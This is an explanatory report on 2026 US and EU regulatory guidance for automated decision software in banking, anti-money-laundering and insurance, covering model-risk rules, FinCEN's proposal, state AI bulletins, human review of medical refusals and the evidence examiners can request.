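Few customers contest a decision, so supervisors often have to find the mistakes a firm has missed. Their guidance on decision software is mostly advisory in the US, but it supplements binding laws on lending, insurance and financial crime.

### The April 2026 guidance on models

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the OCC replaced their guidance on model risk, the losses that can result from decisions based on a model's output. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, supersedes the main 2011 guidance and a 2021 statement on models used in anti-money-laundering compliance. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), or Bulletin 2026-13, also withdraws the agency's 1997 guidance to examiners on credit-scoring models.

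The new guidance is advisory. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. For example, if a bank never tests its scoring model and the model approves thousands of loans that default, the OCC could treat the missing tests as an unsafe practice, even though the bank has broken no rule in the guidance.

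The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It may also be relevant to a smaller bank with many complex models or an unusual business, such as a $5 billion bank that lends nationwide through an online scoring system.

Under the guidance, a bank should check a model more closely if it affects a large part of the business or serves an important purpose. The agencies generally consider models that help a bank meet regulatory requirements riskier than others, so an alert-scoring model may deserve close attention even though it earns the bank nothing. Independent experts should be able to challenge a model and have enough standing to get it changed. The bank should normally validate a model before using it. If an urgent need makes that impossible, the bank should consider limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely.

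The guidance also recommends "outcomes analysis", which compares a model's predictions with what happened. That is straightforward for approved loans, but the agencies offer no method for refused applications or other cases whose outcomes nobody sees.

### Software outside the guidance

The agencies define a model as a complex method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into quantitative estimates. They exclude simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no such theory behind them. They also exclude generative and agentic AI, which they call "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank could therefore face different guidance for closing the same alert depending on whether it used a statistical model, a fixed rule or generative AI.

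| What closes the alert | April model guidance | OCC's November framework |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed rule, such as "close if under $1,000" | Usually excluded | May apply if an agent carries out the rule |
| A statistical score | Covered | Less relevant |
| A language-model agent | Excluded | Covered |

The first row can be hard to apply. If a bank used statistical analysis to choose the $1,000 limit, the rule may have enough theory behind it to count as a model.

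The framework in the last column is the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), issued on 4 November. "Super intelligence" is the US government's new name for artificial intelligence and does not describe how capable the software is. The framework is advisory and covers uses including credit decisions, payments and fraud detection. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC wrote it for examiners and does not expect banks to assess themselves against it.

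OCC (2026) suggests that controls could increase with the harm a failure would cause, however sophisticated the software is. A simple agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. By the same reasoning, an agent that closes alerts would need stronger controls than one that summarises them for an analyst.

The OCC's framework distinguishes a "human in the loop", who approves an action before it happens, from a "human on the loop", who monitors the system and can intervene. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may choose between them based on the consequences, the number of cases and how easily it can reverse a mistake. For example, a bank can reopen a closed alert a week later, but the money may already be gone. The law firm's summary also mentions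 monitoring for rare events that could cause serious harm, which an average error rate would not reveal.

Examiners were asking about AI before the framework appeared. *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026) cites a Reuters report from June that such questions had become part of routine examinations. State agencies supervise about 79 per cent of US banks. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that their umbrella group published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use.

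### FinCEN's plan to focus on higher risks

FinCEN's *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026), a proposed rule published in April, would require banks and other financial firms to direct more attention and resources to higher-risk customers and activities than to lower-risk ones. FinCEN accepts that no firm can detect and report every suspicious transaction.

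The proposal separates establishing a programme from carrying it out. To establish one, a bank needs suitable policies and controls, independent testing, staff training and a responsible officer. It must then implement the programme "in all material respects". If the design is sound, FinCEN and the bank supervisors acting for it could take major action under the programme rule only over a significant or systemic failure to implement it. They could still act against a badly designed programme, including one that was sound until the bank failed to update it as its risks changed.

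FinCEN's examples of serious implementation failures include controls that staff do not carry out on time because resources have become inadequate, and monitoring systems that miss material volumes or types of transactions. It says a bank might learn of such problems from independent tests, comments from examiners and staff, and reports of material backlogs. A bank that does not respond reasonably to these warnings would risk major action.

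The higher threshold may change less than it seems to. *Old Wine New Bottles* (2026), a legal commentary from Subject to Inquiry, notes that FinCEN's director said in 2014 that the agency brought civil actions over "pervasive and systemic, or egregious, failures". The proposal would make that practice a rule. It would also require bank supervisors to give FinCEN at least 30 days' notice of a significant action in most cases, and to consider FinCEN's views.

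The rule does not appear to be final. Comments closed on 9 June, and the accounting firm BDO notes that FinCEN has announced no target date for finishing it. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026), dated 26 October, still describes the bank supervisors' matching rules as proposals, including one that the Federal Reserve added in July. FinCEN proposes that its rule take effect 12 months after it issues the final version. Until then, banks must follow the existing requirements, and the proposal shows only what FinCEN intends.

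### Open questions about automatic closure

Neither the model guidance nor the proposal states how many reportable alerts a bank's software may wrongly close. Suppose the software closes 100,000 alerts in a year, audits suggest that 500 of them should have led to reports, and the bank files 1,000 reports that year. The software is wrong on only 0.5 per cent of closures, but the bank misses a third of the alerts it should have reported. An examiner who looked at the second figure would be much more likely to call the failure significant.

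It is also unclear how far a low risk rating justifies closing an alert unread. FinCEN wants banks to spend less on low-risk activity and does not want examiners to second-guess reasonable decisions about resources. But it warns banks not to dismiss possible structuring (splitting cash deposits to avoid reports) without checking for links to crimes such as drug trafficking. A bank that automatically closed every alert on small cash deposits would ignore that warning.

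FinCEN and the bank supervisors may disagree about how model-risk principles should apply to anti-money-laundering systems. FinCEN shares some of the industry's concerns that the principles are too burdensome and poorly suited to these systems. The bank supervisors withdrew their 2021 statement on the systems a week after FinCEN's proposal appeared in the Federal Register, but their new guidance does not exempt these systems. FinCEN says it intends to work with the supervisors on this issue.

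The proposal would probably not protect a bank that ignored warnings from its own tests and staff, as U.S. Bank did. A bank that never tested the alerts it closed would receive fewer warnings, but examiners would also ask what it should have known, and independent testing of the programme is already compulsory. The separate duty to report suspicious transactions would also remain. Until the agencies settle these questions, a bank's best protection is probably to sample closed alerts regularly and record what it changed as a result.

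### US rules for insurers

States are the main regulators of US insurers. In December 2023 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators coordinate, adopted a model bulletin on AI, and about half the states have since issued a version of it. These states expect each insurer to keep a written programme for AI systems that affect consumers, covering governance, testing and vendors. The bulletin is advisory, but the state laws it cites on unfair discrimination and claims handling are binding whether a person or software makes the decision.

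The NAIC has also developed an evaluation tool, which a group of states began testing in 2026. Its questionnaires cover how much an insurer uses AI, how it governs that use, which systems carry the most risk and what data they rely on. No state has to use the tool, but an insurer generally has to answer its regulator's requests for information in an examination.

Colorado has binding rules on insurers' use of external consumer data and algorithms that rely on it. A 2021 law bars insurers from using either in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex, disability and other protected characteristics. A regulation under that law requires insurers to have a governance and risk-management framework for such data and models. It first applied to life insurers in 2023, and the state extended it to private car and health insurers in 2025. External data includes credit scores, so the rules apply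 to many of the life insurers that let applicants skip medical tests.

New York's Department of Financial Services took a softer approach in Circular Letter No. 7 of July 2024, which covers underwriting and pricing. The letter is advisory, but it explains how the department interprets binding insurance and discrimination law. The department tells insurers to test whether external data or AI has a disproportionate effect on protected groups, and to look for a less discriminatory alternative if it does. Insurers cannot use a vendor's trade secrets to justify giving a customer vague reasons.

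### Laws on who may refuse a medical claim

Some states now require human review of medical refusals. Since January 2025, California has required a doctor or another qualified health professional to make any refusal based on medical necessity. Software can assist, but it must take account of the patient's own medical history and circumstances. A 2025 Texas law bars automated systems from making such refusals "wholly or partly". Since July 2026, Arizona has required a medical director to review each such refusal personally and use independent medical judgement. Batch signatures like those reported at Cigna would be weak evidence of compliance with these laws.

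The state laws bind the insurers they cover, but they leave large gaps. Federal law generally keeps states from regulating health plans that employers fund themselves and overrides most state rules for Medicare Advantage. The state laws also concern medical care, so they don't stop a car insurer from refusing a claim automatically.

### The EU AI Act and EIOPA's opinion

The EU AI Act is binding and puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses. These include assessing individuals' creditworthiness, and assessing their risk and setting their prices in life and health insurance. The credit category excludes systems that detect financial fraud.

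| Use of software | High-risk under the Act? |
|---|---|
| Scoring a person for a loan | Yes |
| Pricing a person's life or health insurance | Yes |
| Detecting financial fraud | No, under the exception |
| Scoring a company for a loan | Not in the credit category |
| Pricing car or home insurance | Not in the insurance category |

Whether the exception applies depends on what the system is for. If a lender used a fraud score to judge whether applicants could afford to repay, it would probably be assessing their creditworthiness and could not rely on the exception.

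The developer of a high-risk system must manage its risks, use suitable data, document how it works and design it so that people can oversee it. The lender or insurer using the system must assign that oversight to people with the competence and authority to do it, so an underwriter who is not allowed to depart from the score would be a poor choice. The lender or insurer must also keep the system's logs and assess its effects on people's fundamental rights.

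These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The start date for credit and insurance systems is now reported as 2 December 2027, but firms should confirm it in the EU's Official Journal before planning around it.

In August 2025, EIOPA, the EU's insurance authority, published an opinion on AI systems that the AI Act does not class as high-risk, which can include those used for claims handling and car-insurance pricing. The advisory opinion is addressed to national supervisors. EIOPA explains how existing insurance law applies to matters such as data quality, record-keeping, fairness and human oversight, and expects stricter controls where a system could do more harm.

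### Evidence an examiner can ask for

An examiner can ask for a document even when no rule requires the firm to have it. The table shows which items US banks must have and which are only good practice.

| Evidence | Status for US banks |
|---|---|
| Reasons for each cut-off | Advisory, as part of documenting a model's design |
| Referral and override rates | Advisory |
| Age of the backlog | Advisory as a report, but deadlines for credit decisions and suspicious activity reports are binding |
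| Tests of automated outcomes | Advisory for models, but independent testing of money-laundering programmes is binding |
| Vendor documents | Advisory |
| A named owner | Advisory for each system, but a money-laundering compliance officer is binding |

A firm should record its reasons for a cut-off in enough detail for an examiner to recalculate it. The lender in the earlier example could list on a single page the costs and underwriter error rates behind its 2.7 per cent limit for automatic approval. The page should also give the date of each change and who approved it. If the only recorded reason for a change is that the queue was too long, the examiner can conclude that the lender based the cut-off on staffing.

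Referral rates need a stated denominator, and override rates should show approvals and refusals separately. Suppose underwriters reverse 100 of 2,000 recommendations, an overall rate of 5 per cent. If all 100 reversals turn approvals into refusals, the lender may have a problem that the overall rate doesn't show.

An average can also hide the oldest cases in a backlog. If 1,900 alerts have waited three days and 100 have waited 90 days, the average wait is about seven days. An examiner should ask how many cases have passed each age limit, and whether the firm counts alerts that expired or that software closed to shorten the queue.

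For tests of automated outcomes, the examiner needs the sampling method and the results, including what the firm did about bad ones.

The Federal Reserve and the other agencies expect a bank, as part of sound practice, to validate a model it buys and monitor the results, even though the vendor may refuse to share its code or training data. The bank can run several thousand of its own past applications through the model and compare the scores with the actual outcomes. Its contract should also require the vendor to announce changes to the model, because an update could move applicants across a cut-off without the bank changing anything.

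The named owner should be someone who can change the cut-off, pay for more reviewers or switch the software off. If one manager controls the model and another controls the staffing budget, the examiner should ask which of them has to act when an audit finds too many missed cases.
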